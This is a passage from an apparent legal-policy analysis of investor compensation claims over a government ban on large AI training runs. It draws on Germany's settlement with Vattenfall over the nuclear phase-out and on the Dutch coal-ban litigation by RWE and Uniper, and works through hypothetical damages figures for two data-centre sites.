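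That argument would be convincing if the project had guards, outside inspectors and tested methods of containing a model, all of which Site B lacked. It would be much less convincing if the project used the same methods as Site B to train larger models than Site B had planned. A tribunal could compare the second situation with India's decision to leave part of the S-band in commercial use while claiming that the military urgently needed more of it.

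The project would weaken a plea of necessity most. If training was acceptable under government supervision, Site B's owner could argue that the state should have supervised Site B instead of closing it. The owner could also argue that the state was now contributing to the peril. The government would need to show that it could not have made Site B safe, or that each additional site added a serious risk.

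Selling the project's models or computing power would also weaken the security defense. If the project spent 60% of its computing on military work and 40% on commercial services, a tribunal might follow *Devas* and accept the security defense only for the 60%. Earning money from AI may be a legitimate public purpose, but it is not an essential security interest.

Under a self-judging clause, the government's own training project would matter only as possible evidence of bad faith, and under the US agreement with Korea it might not matter at all. Such clauses often let a state withhold sensitive information. But if a tribunal can review the state's use of the clause, a government that kept its evidence secret could fail to prove that closing Site B was necessary while its own project continued.

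## What did Germany pay Vattenfall for closing its nuclear plants, and why?

In March 2021 Germany agreed to pay the Swedish state-owned company Vattenfall €1.425 billion, about 30% of the €4.7 billion that Vattenfall had claimed under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). It did so mainly because its Constitutional Court had ruled that the nuclear phase-out left Vattenfall and its German competitor RWE with electricity production rights they could no longer use. RWE, which had no treaty claim, got the same price per megawatt-hour. The arbitration may have pushed Germany to settle, but the tribunal never decided whether Germany had broken the treaty.

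### The extension and its reversal

The dispute goes back to a 2002 law, according to *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on its main nuclear ruling. The law, based on an agreement with the energy companies, let each plant produce a fixed amount of electricity before it had to close. A company could transfer unused amounts to another plant, and the law set no final closing date.

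A later government wanted to keep nuclear power for longer, and in late 2010 parliament allowed the plants to generate enough extra electricity to run for another twelve years on average. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and within days the German government announced a nuclear moratorium. A law that took effect on 6 August canceled this extra allowance and set a closing date for every plant, the last at the end of 2022.

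Vattenfall owned two-thirds of the Brunsbüttel plant and half of the Krümmel plant (Páez-Salgado, 2021, *A Battle on Two Fronts*). Both lost their right to operate as soon as the law took effect, although technical faults had kept them offline most of the time since 2007. Vattenfall also had a smaller share in a third plant, Brokdorf, which was allowed to run until the end of 2021. The German company E.ON owned the rest of all three.

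### Nine years of arbitration

Vattenfall and its German subsidiaries filed for arbitration at ICSID on 14 May 2012. ICSID's *Order of the Tribunal Taking Note of the Discontinuance of the Proceeding* (2021), which closed the case, lists five claims under the ECT. Vattenfall alleged that Germany had:

- expropriated its investments unlawfully
- broken obligations it had entered into with Vattenfall
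- breached fair and equitable treatment
- acted unreasonably and in a discriminatory way
- failed to give the investments the most constant protection and security

Germany denied every breach and argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction. Vattenfall was also challenging the phase-out in the Constitutional Court, but said it could not wait years for that court before going to ICSID. The court ruled first, in December 2016. The tribunal had heard the whole case that October and was still waiting for the parties' final submissions.

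The tribunal then asked for arguments on the court's ruling, the intra-EU objection and damages. Germany twice tried and failed to remove all three arbitrators. The tribunal held a second hearing, on damages, in November 2020. The parties suspended the case in March 2021, and the tribunal closed it that November.

In the closing order, the arbitrators wrote that the case was about whether a country that democratically chooses to give up nuclear power should compensate the owners whose plants must close early, not about whether Germany should have nuclear plants. A tribunal could treat a training ban the same way, accepting the ban and asking only who should bear its cost. But the arbitrators did not answer their own question, so the passage is not evidence that Germany owed Vattenfall anything under the treaty.

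### How much did Vattenfall claim?

Published figures for Vattenfall's claim range from €4.3 billion to about €7 billion. UNCTAD's *Vattenfall v. Germany (II)* and Páez-Salgado both give €4.7 billion. The highest figure, "up to €7 billion", comes from a website's introduction to Boué's *Vattenfall vs. Germany* (2021), a critical guest comment by an arbitration lawyer.

| Claim | What the figure probably measures | Germany's payment as a share |
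|---|---|---|
| €4.3 billion | Claim after some reductions, without interest | 33% |
| €4.7 billion | Claim before the reductions, without interest | 30% |
| €7 billion | Claim with interest | 20% |

Interest could easily explain the highest figure. Vattenfall's experts valued its loss as of 14 March 2011, and €4.7 billion grows to about €7 billion in ten years at 4% compound interest. Vattenfall also reduced its claim six times between 2019 and 2021, which may explain the lowest figure. Five of the reductions were for production rights that Krümmel had sold to E.ON, and one was for the sale of salvaged parts. This explanation is less certain because the order does not give the reductions in euros.

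People usually cite the 30% figure, but 20% may be the fairer comparison. Germany's payment took interest into account, and the 20% figure compares it with a claim that also includes interest.

### What the Constitutional Court decided

The Federal Constitutional Court first had to decide whether a company owned by the Swedish state could complain about a violation of its property rights. According to the headnotes to its *Judgment of the First Senate of 6 December 2016* (2016), the court allowed this as an exception for commercial companies owned by another EU member state. Without that exception, Vattenfall could not have challenged the law directly.

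The judges then upheld most of the phase-out. Parliament had a legitimate aim in reducing the risk to people's lives and health. It could also respond to Fukushima even though the accident had revealed no new danger in German plants. The judges reasoned that decisions about a high-risk technology depend heavily on how much risk the public will accept, so an event that changes only public awareness can still matter.

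The judges also found no expropriation. Under the German constitution, an expropriation requires the state or someone else to acquire the property, and nobody had acquired Vattenfall's plants. The arbitrators would not have had to follow this definition, because the ECT also covers indirect expropriation.

Parliament could even cancel the 2010 extension without paying for the twelve years of lost production. The extra production came from a political decision, and the companies had done nothing to earn it and had too little time to adapt their businesses to it.

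#### Two losses that needed a remedy

The first problem concerned the production rights that parliament had granted in 2002, partly to make up for the original decision to end nuclear power. This gave the companies particularly good reason to rely on them. After 2011, E.ON and a fourth company, EnBW, could still use their rights by transferring them to plants that stayed open longer, but Vattenfall and RWE did not have enough capacity left in their own plants to use all of theirs. The judges found this unequal and said parliament could have avoided it by setting different closing dates, without delaying the final exit.

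The second problem was money that companies had spent because of the extension. The government had encouraged them to invest, and they could not have expected it to reverse its policy before the next election. Germany owed them a remedy for investments made between 28 October 2010, when parliament voted for the extension, and 16 March 2011, when the government announced the moratorium.

#### The failed law of 2018

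The court gave parliament until 30 June 2018 to fix both problems. Parliament passed a compensation law that July, but the law was to take effect only if the European Commission approved it or issued a binding confirmation that it did not need approval. The Commission's competition department sent only a non-binding letter. In September 2020 the court ruled that the law had never taken effect (Federal Constitutional Court, *The Sixteenth Amendment of 10 July 2018 to the Atomic Energy Act*, 2020).

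The law would not have solved the problem anyway. It required Vattenfall to try to sell its unused rights to competitors on reasonable terms before it could ask the state for money. Vattenfall could not know in advance which terms would count as reasonable, so it risked either selling too cheaply or getting nothing. The law also limited compensation to two-thirds of Brunsbüttel's unused rights and half of Krümmel's, to match Vattenfall's shares in the plants. The judges thought this might reduce Vattenfall's compensation twice, because it might also have to share the money with E.ON.

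### The 2021 settlement

The government announced the settlement on 5 March 2021 and signed the contract on 25 March. The amounts in the table come from the federal government's draft of the law that put the settlement into effect, *Entwurf eines Achtzehnten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Atomgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021).

| Company | For unusable production rights (€ million) | For stranded investments (€ million) | Total (€ million) |
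|---|---|---|---|
| Vattenfall | 1,425.4 | 0 | 1,425.4 |
| RWE | 860.4 | 20 | 880.4 |
| EnBW | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| E.ON | 0 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Total | 2,285.8 | 142.5 | 2,428.3 |

Almost all the money was for the 2002 production rights. Only 6% of the total was for the sudden reversal of the 2010 extension, the best-known part of the story, and Vattenfall received none of that 6%.

The German environment ministry's summary of the terms, *Wesentliche Ergebnisse der Gespräche mit den EVU*, shows how the two sides calculated the main payments. They priced unusable generation rights at €33.22 per megawatt-hour. RWE had 25.9 million megawatt-hours it could not use, worth €860 million, and Vattenfall had about 35.4 million, worth €1,175 million. E.ON agreed to buy another 13 million from Vattenfall at €13.92 each, and the government agreed to pay the remaining €19.30, which added €251 million to its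 bill.

Vattenfall's *Understanding to terminate disputes on German nuclear phase out* (2021) puts its total at €1.606 billion, including €181 million from E.ON. Not all of the total is extra income, because the settlement also reversed Krümmel's earlier sales of production rights to E.ON, and the state's payment was subject to tax.

In return, the companies dropped all their cases over the phase-out, including the arbitration, and gave up the right to bring new ones. Vattenfall and Germany each paid their own costs in the arbitration, and they split the tribunal's costs.

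### Was this the price of breaking a treaty?

The government calculated the payment from electricity prices since 2019, subtracting the full cost of production and adjusting for interest, tax and other factors. It aimed to put Vattenfall and RWE in the same position as competitors that could still use their rights. A tribunal that found a breach of the ECT would instead have assessed what Vattenfall's investment would have been worth if Germany had respected the treaty. This difference suggests that the payment was not calculated as treaty damages.

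Germany's payments depended on whether a company could still use its production rights, and a foreign owner got no better terms than a German one. RWE, a German company, could not bring a treaty claim against its own country, yet it received €33.22 per megawatt-hour, the same rate as Vattenfall. E.ON, also German, owned half of Krümmel and a third of Brunsbüttel but received nothing for lost production because it could use its share of the rights elsewhere.

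EU rules on state aid also limited what Germany could pay. The Commission had told the government that it did not need formal approval if the payments met the Constitutional Court's requirements without exceeding them, so Germany could not openly add a premium to end the arbitration. This also gave the government a reason to present the whole sum as required by the court, so its account of the payment is not entirely neutral.

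#### The case that the arbitration helped

The Constitutional Court required a remedy but left its form and amount to parliament, as the settlement contract acknowledges (Deutscher Bundestag, *Öffentlich-rechtlicher Vertrag über die Zahlung eines finanziellen Ausgleichs aufgrund des beschleunigten Atomausstiegs*, 2021). The arbitration could therefore have influenced how much Germany paid, even though it did not create the obligation to pay.

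Germany had the arbitration in mind when it settled. *Germany agrees to pay energy companies over 2 billion euros* (Amelang, 2021) reports that Jochen Flasbarth, a senior environment ministry official, defended the settlement as costing much less than the sum at stake before the tribunal in Washington. Vattenfall had told the tribunal that the failed 2018 law showed why it needed arbitration, since years of litigation in Germany had still not produced any money.

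Boué thought that Germany's defeats in the arbitration had made it more willing to settle. The tribunal had rejected the intra-EU objection in 2018 but left the other jurisdictional questions open, so Boué overstated those defeats when he wrote that Germany had lost all its objections to jurisdiction. He also argued that Germany gave up too early. Two days before Germany announced the settlement, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice had backed the intra-EU objection to ECT claims, which made it more likely that Vattenfall could never enforce an award in the EU.

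The arbitration may have raised the rate somewhat, even though RWE received the same one. Paying RWE less than Vattenfall would have created new unequal treatment, so any increase would have gone to both companies. The arbitration probably also made a quick settlement more attractive. But Germany would have had to pay both companies without it, and nobody can say how much of the €1.425 billion was due to the treaty. The 30% ratio is therefore a weak basis for predicting awards over a training ban.

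### Vattenfall's earlier case over a coal plant

Vattenfall had already brought one claim against Germany under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). In 2009 it sought about €1.4 billion because Hamburg had limited how much river water Vattenfall's new coal plant at Moorburg could use for cooling. The parties settled in 2010 without damages or a ruling on liability, and Hamburg issued a new permit with looser limits. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice found that Germany had broken EU nature protection law when it approved the plant.

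The Moorburg case shows that an investor can use a claim to get a rule weakened rather than to win compensation. The owner of a data center might likewise offer to drop its claim if the government let it finish a training run. That could cost the government less than compensation, but it could defeat the purpose of the ban.

### What carries over to a training ban?

#### Fixed production rights

The nuclear companies in Germany could measure their loss because the law had allowed each plant to generate a fixed number of megawatt-hours. Data centers usually have no similar allowance, because even a long power contract does not guarantee any amount of training.

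Governments might create such rights if they limited training before they banned it. Suppose a law let Site B train for another 1,000 days in return for the owner dropping a lawsuit over an earlier limit. If the government then closed the site after 600 days, the owner would have 400 unused days. At a profit of $5 million a day, those days would be worth $2 billion, of which $800 million would belong to the fund that owns 40% of Site B. This case would be much closer to Vattenfall's than a ban on a site that had only a building permit.

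As in the comparison with E.ON, an owner that could move its unused days to another site might lose little, while an owner with only one site would lose them all. A government could reduce the compensation it owed by letting owners transfer or sell their unused days, if the owners knew the terms in advance.

#### A reversal within a year

Governments inviting AI investment today could also change course quickly. Under the German approach, a quick reversal would help an investor recover money it spent because of a specific new policy, but not the profits it had hoped to make. Suppose parliament passed a law in January to encourage training at sites like Site B, the developer spent another $3 billion there, and parliament banned training in August. The fund could claim up to $1.2 billion for its 40% share of that spending, less the new equipment's remaining value. It would have a weaker argument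 for recovering its share of the $17 billion the owners had spent before the law.

The investor would also need something comparable to the 2010 extension, which was an act of parliament that applied directly to its plants.

#### Judging the risk

The Constitutional Court's reasoning would help a government that banned training after a serious accident abroad. The government could argue that it was entitled to reassess the risk even if the accident provided no new information about models trained at home. The argument would be somewhat weaker for AI than for nuclear power. Germany has regulated nuclear power as a special danger for decades, so the owner of an ordinary data center could more reasonably say than a nuclear operator that it had not expected such strict treatment.

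A Gulf state fund might not be able to make a constitutional complaint in Germany. The exception that helped Vattenfall relied partly on EU law, and the headnotes refer only to companies owned by EU member states. A company owned by Abu Dhabi could not be sure of the same access, so it might depend more on its investment treaty than Vattenfall did.

#### Short-lived chips

A nuclear plant can run for decades, but an AI chip may lose most of its value within a few years, so the loss from a ban would depend heavily on when it took effect. If Site B's chips cost $10 billion and lost their value evenly over five years, they would be worth $4 billion after three, and the fund's share of them would have fallen from $4 billion to $1.6 billion. The buildings and the grid connection would keep their value for longer.

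Delay would also harm a data center's owner more than it harmed the German companies. They waited more than five years for the first ruling and ten for the settlement to take effect, but could still use some of their production rights because other plants were running. After five years, Site B's chips would be worth almost nothing, so permission to use them again would help little and only money could make up for the loss.

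## What came of the RWE and Uniper claims over the Dutch coal ban?

RWE and Uniper, two German energy companies, claimed about €2.4 billion over the Dutch ban on burning coal for electricity. Both dropped their arbitrations before a tribunal decided whether the ban broke the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). They also sued in the Dutch courts, which ruled for the state, mainly because the courts found that the companies should have foreseen such a measure when they invested. The law also gave their plants five or ten years' notice, and a sudden training ban would not give data centers that much time.

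### The law and the plants

In October 2017 a new Dutch government promised to close the country's coal plants by 2030. The law that followed took effect on 20 December 2019, according to the Hague Court of Appeal's ruling on Uniper's plant (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). It forbids generating electricity from coal but does not order any plant to close, so an owner may switch to another fuel. The ban's starting date for each plant depends on how efficiently the plant turns fuel into electricity.

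| Plant | Owner | Opened | No coal from | Sum claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eemshaven | RWE | 2015 | 2030 | €1.4 billion |
| Maasvlakte | Uniper | 2016 | 2030 | About €1 billion |
| Amer | RWE | 1993 | 2025 | €62 million |

The two large sums come from DutchNews.nl's *RWE and Uniper lose damages claim for coal plant closure* (2022). Uniper had spent about €1.6 billion building its plant.

Parliament provided no general compensation. A hardship clause lets the minister compensate an owner if the ban hits it disproportionately hard compared with other coal plant owners. RWE called the clause meaningless because the few owners left were all in the same position.

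### How the arbitrations ended

RWE filed its case at ICSID on 2 February 2021. According to ECOLEX's *RWE v. Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2026), RWE complained that it lacked adequate time and resources to move away from coal. Uniper filed a separate case later in 2021.

The Netherlands could raise the intra-EU objection before the tribunals. Without waiting for them to rule on it, the Netherlands asked a court in Germany, where both companies are based, to declare the arbitrations inadmissible.

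Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Klimaat en Energie* (2023), a letter from the Dutch climate minister to parliament, reports the ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice on 27 July 2023. The court held that, after *Achmea*, the ECT's arbitration clause could not support RWE's and Uniper's claims. It upheld a Cologne court's ruling of 1 September 2022, which an earlier letter published by the Tweede Kamer also reports. The Federal Court refused to extend the declaration to future arbitrations by the two companies.

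The German rulings could not end the cases by themselves, because an ICSID tribunal decides on its own jurisdiction. Uniper had already given up its case. The German government rescued the company in 2022 after it lost its Russian gas supplies, and in return required it to drop the arbitration, according to answers that the minister gave the Tweede Kamer. The tribunal closed the case on 17 March 2023 and refused to make Uniper pay the Dutch government's costs.

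RWE asked to withdraw on 16 October 2023, less than three months after losing in the Federal Court. The Netherlands agreed but wanted RWE to pay the arbitration costs. IISD's *High-profile coal phase-out intra-EU arbitration discontinued* reported the end of the case in January 2024. The two cases had cost the Netherlands €5.4 million by July 2023, according to *RWE’s arbitration case against Dutch state over coal ban inadmissible*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of multinational companies.

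These outcomes are poor evidence of how a Gulf or Japanese investor would fare. The intra-EU objection would not apply to such an investor, and few investors will need a bailout from a government that wants them to drop their claim.

### The first Dutch judgments

In the Dutch courts, the companies relied on the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They accepted that the state could ban coal but argued that it had to compensate them. The District Court in The Hague rejected their claims on 30 November 2022.

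GAVC Law's *Dutch court denies RWE, Uniper damages for coal phase-out* (2022), a commentary by the lawyer Geert van Calster, explains the reasoning in Uniper's case. The state argued that uncertain future earnings were not property. The judges disagreed, partly because Uniper had a long lease on its site, but they found that the ban regulated the plant's use and did not expropriate it. Uniper could use the site for other things, though the profit from them was uncertain, as it is for any energy investment.

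The judges also thought that the owners could have foreseen the ban. According to SOMO's *Dutch court dismisses damage claims by RWE and Uniper*, the test was whether a ban was foreseeable if the plants did not cut their emissions very significantly before 2020. The court expected companies to be especially alert when society was debating whether their activity should be allowed, as is already happening with frontier AI training.

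### The rulings on appeal

The Court of Appeal heard the cases on all three plants together in January 2025. On 24 June it rejected Uniper's appeal and, in a separate ruling, RWE's appeal over Amer (Gerechtshof Den Haag, 2025). Neither ruling gives the result for Eemshaven, RWE's largest claim. RWE would have had trouble distinguishing Eemshaven from Uniper's Maasvlakte plant, because the two are about the same age and the government had issued the same warnings about both. It is unclear whether either company appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, so the rulings may not be final.

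#### When does a ban amount to a taking?

Under European human rights law, a state that takes property must normally compensate the owner. If the state only regulates how the owner uses the property, a lack of compensation is just one factor in deciding whether the rule is fair. Uniper therefore argued that the ban was a de facto taking, meaning it had the same effect as a formal one.

The court used a test from the Supreme Court's 2016 ruling on a fur farming ban. Under that test, courts consider the effect on the business as a whole. Even a ban that forces the business to end is not a de facto taking if the owner keeps some economic interest in the assets or a meaningful use for them. The owner has to prove that it has neither.

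Uniper said that it would have to close Maasvlakte in 2030 because converting the plant to biomass or hydrogen would not be profitable, and it submitted consultants' reports in support. The state cited Uniper's 2022 sustainability report, in which the company wrote that coal power had no future there but that "the facilities themselves do". Uniper had also announced plans for a 100 MW green hydrogen plant at Maasvlakte. The Hague Court of Appeal concluded that it was not yet certain that the power station would close.

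The court added that closure would not be a taking anyway. Uniper had a lease of more than 79 years on well-connected industrial land and had recently built a large energy storage system on a neighboring plot. The lease allowed only a coal or biomass plant and related activities, but the judges thought the port authority might well agree to change that.

Uniper's best evidence was that the minister responsible for the law had told parliament the ban would become a closure law and, in a sense, expropriation if the plants had no alternative use. The court gave this little weight because he had said it in a debate, apparently without a full legal assessment.

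#### The four factors

Since there was no taking, the court considered four factors to decide whether the ban struck a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's rights.

| Factor | Maasvlakte | Amer |
|---|---|---|
| How severe was the interference? | Very severe, if the plant has to close | Moderate at most |
| Was it foreseeable at the time of investment? | Yes, in April 2009 | Yes, in autumn 2009 |
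| When did the ban start? | After ten years, which gave the state some support | After five years, which also supported the state |
| How effective was the ban? | Effective enough | Effective enough |

To judge how severely the ban affected each owner, the court assumed the worst case, which for Maasvlakte meant closure about fifteen years after opening. The state argued that the ban would cause no loss because coal would be unprofitable by 2030 anyway, but the court found that the state had not proved this. Uniper's *Business and key financials* now describes a plan to end the company's commercial coal generation by 2029, though the ban may be one of the reasons.

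RWE had much less to lose at Amer. It had gradually converted the plant to biomass with €2.3 billion in state support, and by 2025 the plant burned no coal. RWE wanted to be able to switch back to coal when the biomass subsidy ended in 2027. The Hague Court of Appeal held that if Amer closed then, the end of the subsidy would be the main cause. The plant was also old, and its technical life would end in 2033.

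**Foreseeability** weighed most heavily against the companies. From 2005 onward, ministers had repeatedly said that new coal plants were welcome only if they fitted within climate policy. In 2007 the environment minister told parliament that coal plants' emissions would eventually be incompatible with the government's climate goals. The government expected the industry to capture the carbon dioxide and store it underground on a large scale by about 2020. Uniper's predecessor, E.ON, wrote in 2008 that it expected full-scale capture at the new plant to be feasible by then, but full-scale capture never happened.

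Uniper argued that nobody had mentioned a ban. The court replied that a large energy company should have realized the government might take another measure to achieve the same result if carbon capture failed. A ban could be foreseeable before the law existed, and a permit with no end date did not guarantee that the plant could burn coal for its whole life. Uniper conceded that the state had never specifically promised this.

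The evidence for that conclusion was mixed. In 2003 the economics minister wrote that anyone considering a coal plant must be certain that it could still run in fifteen years. In 2008 the government told parliament that it would not impose national bans. The court thought that the government's warnings about emissions outweighed these assurances. An investment tribunal that gave the assurances more weight could have reached a different conclusion from the same documents.

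**Start date.** Uniper could burn coal without restriction for ten years after the law took effect. The state had chosen 2030 because it was the latest start date that would still help it meet its international climate obligations. The court gave this some weight but said the main issue was whether the state could end coal burning so early in the plant's life without paying compensation. For the Amer plant, five years had been long enough to go from 80% biomass to 100%.

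**Effectiveness.** The companies said that foreign power plants would replace some of the lost electricity and that other polluters could use the companies' unneeded emission permits. The court accepted that this might reduce the ban's benefit, but the state had wide discretion over climate policy, and the companies did not claim that the ban achieved nothing.

The court concluded that any loss was part of the companies' normal business risk. It did not decide whether the ban breached the ECT, because Uniper alleged a breach without explaining how the treaty's test differed from the test for the right to property.

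### How the four factors would apply to Sites A and B

The Dutch rulings apply European property law, which an investment tribunal would not have to follow, so they matter more directly to an owner suing in a European court. The right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights covers foreign companies even without an investment treaty, so a Japanese owner of a German data center or a private Saudi owner of a British one could rely on it. A state-owned fund might find this harder, because the European Court of Human Rights does not hear claims from government bodies.

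Suppose both sites are in the Netherlands. Site A, like Amer, can keep operating in another way, so the interference is mild and its owner would have little chance of compensation.

Site B is more like Maasvlakte. If its assets would sell for only $2 billion, an investment tribunal might find an expropriation. But under the Dutch test, $2 billion is still an economic interest, so there would probably be no taking. The owner would then have to argue that the ban was unfair because it was so severe.

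That argument would depend mainly on what the owner could have foreseen. The Dutch government had warned coal investors for years, while the warnings about AI have come mostly from companies and their employees. An owner that invested in Site B before any government proposed limits on training would have a better answer than Uniper did. It would lose much of that advantage if the government had said from the start that large training runs could continue only if developers found a reliable way to control their models by 2030. The owner would then have been relying, as the coal companies did, on a technology that did not yet exist.

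The date of the investment could matter more than the age of the site. Amer opened in 1993, but the court asked what RWE could have foreseen when it bought the plant in 2009. If a fund bought its 40% of Site B in 2027, a court taking the same approach would ask what the fund could have foreseen then, even if the developer had started building in 2023. The court also attributed the knowledge of any company in the group to the subsidiary that owned the plant. A fund could therefore have trouble arguing that it didn't know about the risk if a sister company had invested in an AI developer.

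The state would probably find it easier to defend the ban's effectiveness under the Dutch approach than under a plea of necessity. The ban would be less useful if training moved abroad, but under the Dutch approach it would only need to have some effect.

### Why a long transition helped the state

A transition period reduces an owner's loss by giving it time to earn back its investment and prepare another use for the site. The Dutch minister called this compensation in kind. RWE is using the time to consider its options for the Eemshaven plant. CE Delft's *Alternatieven voor de Eemshavencentrale* (2026), a consultancy study, reports that the plant already burns 15% biomass and that RWE is considering switching fully to biomass with carbon capture. The study also looks at hydrogen, iron powder and heat storage.

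The Dutch government did pay one owner that had almost no transition period. Vattenfall had to stop burning coal at its Hemweg plant in Amsterdam at the end of 2019, within days of the law taking effect, and received €52.5 million. Hemweg was an old plant, so the sum is a poor guide to what a new data center would be worth, but the payment suggests that the government treated owners with ten years' notice differently from one with almost none.

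Data centers would need less notice than power plants because chips lose value so quickly. Suppose parliament bans training a year after Site B opens, and the site's $10 billion of chips again lose their value evenly over five years. If the ban takes effect immediately, the owners still have $8 billion invested in chips, and the fund's share is $3.2 billion. With three years' notice, the chips would be worth $2 billion when training had to stop, and the fund's share would be $800 million. The owners would also have had three more years of income.

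A government that feared a catastrophe might be unwilling to wait three years. It could point out that the Dutch state had allowed as much time as its climate obligations permitted, and argue that no transition period would be safe in its own case. A court might accept that as a reason for acting quickly, but the owner would still have had no time to recover its money. The government would then have to rely much more on showing that the owner had invested despite clear warnings.

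## How large could the claims, awards and settlements be?

A fund that lost $4 billion at a closed data center could claim the whole sum, but it would probably recover much less, and quite possibly nothing. The host state would pay $1.2 billion if it settled at the same ratio as Germany did with Vattenfall, about 30% of the claim, and nothing if the case ended like the Dutch coal cases. Allowing for the chance that the fund loses, a rough estimate of the average payment is $340 million for a site in France and far less for one in the United States.

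### How tribunals measure a loss

The basic rule on compensation comes from the 1928 *Chorzów Factory* judgment, which concerned a German-owned nitrate factory that Poland had taken over in Upper Silesia. The Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state must, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of its unlawful act, which lawyers call full reparation. Tribunals compare the investor's actual position with the position it would probably have been in if the state had kept to the treaty.

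That comparison allows for lawful regulation. ExxonMobil accepts this in its case against the Netherlands under the Energy Charter Treaty (ECT). According to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6* (2026), the company argues that compensation should reflect what would have happened without the unlawful elements of the government's demands. A training ban could be lawful in itself but unfair because it gave no notice. Suppose Site B earned its owners $3 billion a year and a fair law would have let it train for one more year. The fund's 40% share of the loss would then be $1.2 billion, even if the closure had cost the fund $4 billion.

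Most treaties set compensation for expropriation at the investment's market value just before the state took it or its plan to do so became known. If the expropriation was unlawful, a tribunal may award full reparation instead.

#### Forecast income or money spent

Tribunals usually value a working business by its expected income. Under the discounted cash flow method, an expert forecasts the cash the business would have produced each year and reduces the later amounts to reflect delay and risk. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If Site B would have produced $5 billion a year for six years, it is worth $21.8 billion at a discount rate of 10%. If its chips would have stayed competitive for only four years and the tribunal uses a rate of 15%, it is worth $14.3 billion, and the fund's share falls from $8.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

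When a business has no record of earning money, tribunals often award what the investor spent. Bear Creek received about 3% of its claim on this basis because it had never built its mine. But tribunals don't always use this method. In 2022, Rockhopper, a British oil company, won €190.7 million from Italy over an offshore field that had never produced oil commercially. It had paid about €36 million for the companies that held the rights, according to an online case summary, *Rockhopper Italia S.p.A., Rockhopper Mediterranean Ltd, and Rockhopper Exploration Plc*. The tribunal used forecast cash flows, and its award was more than five times the purchase price, although Italy had refused the drilling concession only seventeen months after the purchase.

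#### The valuation date

A tribunal normally values the investment as of the date of the breach, so later events matter less. This would help the owner of Site B if the price of computing power collapsed a year after the ban. The state would want the tribunal to take the collapse into account, since the site would have lost value even without the ban.

When an unlawfully taken investment has risen in value since the taking, some tribunals have valued it as of the date of the award. In *ADC v. Hungary* (2006), a case about two airport terminals, the later date increased the compensation. A data center's owner would seldom want the later date for its chips, which would be almost worthless after five years of arbitration, but might want it for a grid connection if power had become scarcer.

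#### Avoidable losses and interest

An investor cannot recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided. If Site B's owners turned down $3 billion for their chips and sold them a year later for $2 billion, a tribunal would probably deduct $3 billion from their damages. The owners would need records showing that they looked for buyers, tried to rent the chips for inference and renegotiated their power contract.

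Interest can add a lot to an award because these cases take so long. Rockhopper's award carried interest at four percentage points above a European interbank rate, compounded annually. At 6% compound interest, a $1 billion loss grows to $1.7 billion over nine years, about as long as Vattenfall's arbitration lasted.

### Why forecasts for a new AI site are easy to attack

A new AI data center has little history, and its main equipment ages quickly. A host state's expert would raise four of the risks to investors that Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) lists in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution: reliance on a few tenants, obsolescence, construction delays and uncertain resale values.

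The assumed useful life of the chips alone can change a damages estimate by billions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that a data center with 1 gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, including replacement costs. For a site half that size, the difference is $3 billion a year.

Income is at least as uncertain. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, examined Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's claim that a gigawatt brings in $40 billion a year. That matches the price in contracts lasting three to six months, but contracts of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half of that. A 500 MW site might earn $20 billion a year at short-term prices, or between $5 billion and almost $10 billion under long contracts.

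Even if both experts used long-contract prices and Epoch AI's costs, their estimates could range from a loss of $1.5 billion a year to a profit of about $6 billion a year. The comparison is rough because the two sources may not assume the same hardware, but it shows how far apart two competent experts could be. A state could use the lower figure to argue that the ban had saved the owners money.

The owner's best answer would be a long lease with a financially strong tenant, because a tribunal could base its forecast on the rent instead of guessing at the future price of computing. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that leases with the largest technology companies make many of these projects possible to finance. However, if the tenant had to keep paying after the ban, the owner would lose very little.

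### Is $40 billion per gigawatt realistic?

Sites A and B each cost $20 billion for 500 MW, or $40 billion per gigawatt. That is close to current estimates, such as Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of about $41 billion for a 1-gigawatt AI campus.

Other figures vary, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, including cooling. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports estimates of $35 billion from the research firm Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. The newest equipment costs more. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* gives $47 billion as Foxconn's upper estimate for sites using Nvidia's latest systems.

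Across this range, a 500 MW site would cost between $15 billion and $30 billion, and a 40% share would cost between $6 billion and $12 billion. The example's $8 billion is a reasonable middle figure if the site's owners also own the chips, but it is much too high if they own only the buildings and power infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh attributes about two-thirds of the cost to computing equipment, so the remaining third would be about $6.7 billion for the whole site and $2.7 billion for the fund's share.

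### The fund's losses at Sites A and B

The fund has $8 billion in each site. Suppose Site A loses 25% of its value when it switches to inference, and Site B loses 50% after its owners have sold or reused what they can. The Site A loss is larger than the 10% assumed earlier, and the Site B loss is close to the milder of the two outcomes for that site.

| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Fund's investment | $8 billion | $8 billion |
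| Loss of value | 25% | 50% |
| Fund's loss | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Settlement at Vattenfall's 30% | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Dutch outcome | $0 | $0 |

Debt would change these figures. Suppose again that lenders supplied $12 billion of each site's cost, so the fund paid only $3.2 billion for its share. At Site B, the $10 billion loss would wipe out the shareholders' investment, including the fund's $3.2 billion, and cost the lenders $2 billion.

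Site A's value would fall by $5 billion, and the shareholders would bear the whole loss. The fund would still lose $2 billion, but this would now be 63% of its investment instead of 25%. It could use the higher percentage to argue that the ban had substantially deprived it of its shares. The state would reply that the site was still operating and that the owners had chosen to borrow so much.

#### What the two precedents can and cannot show

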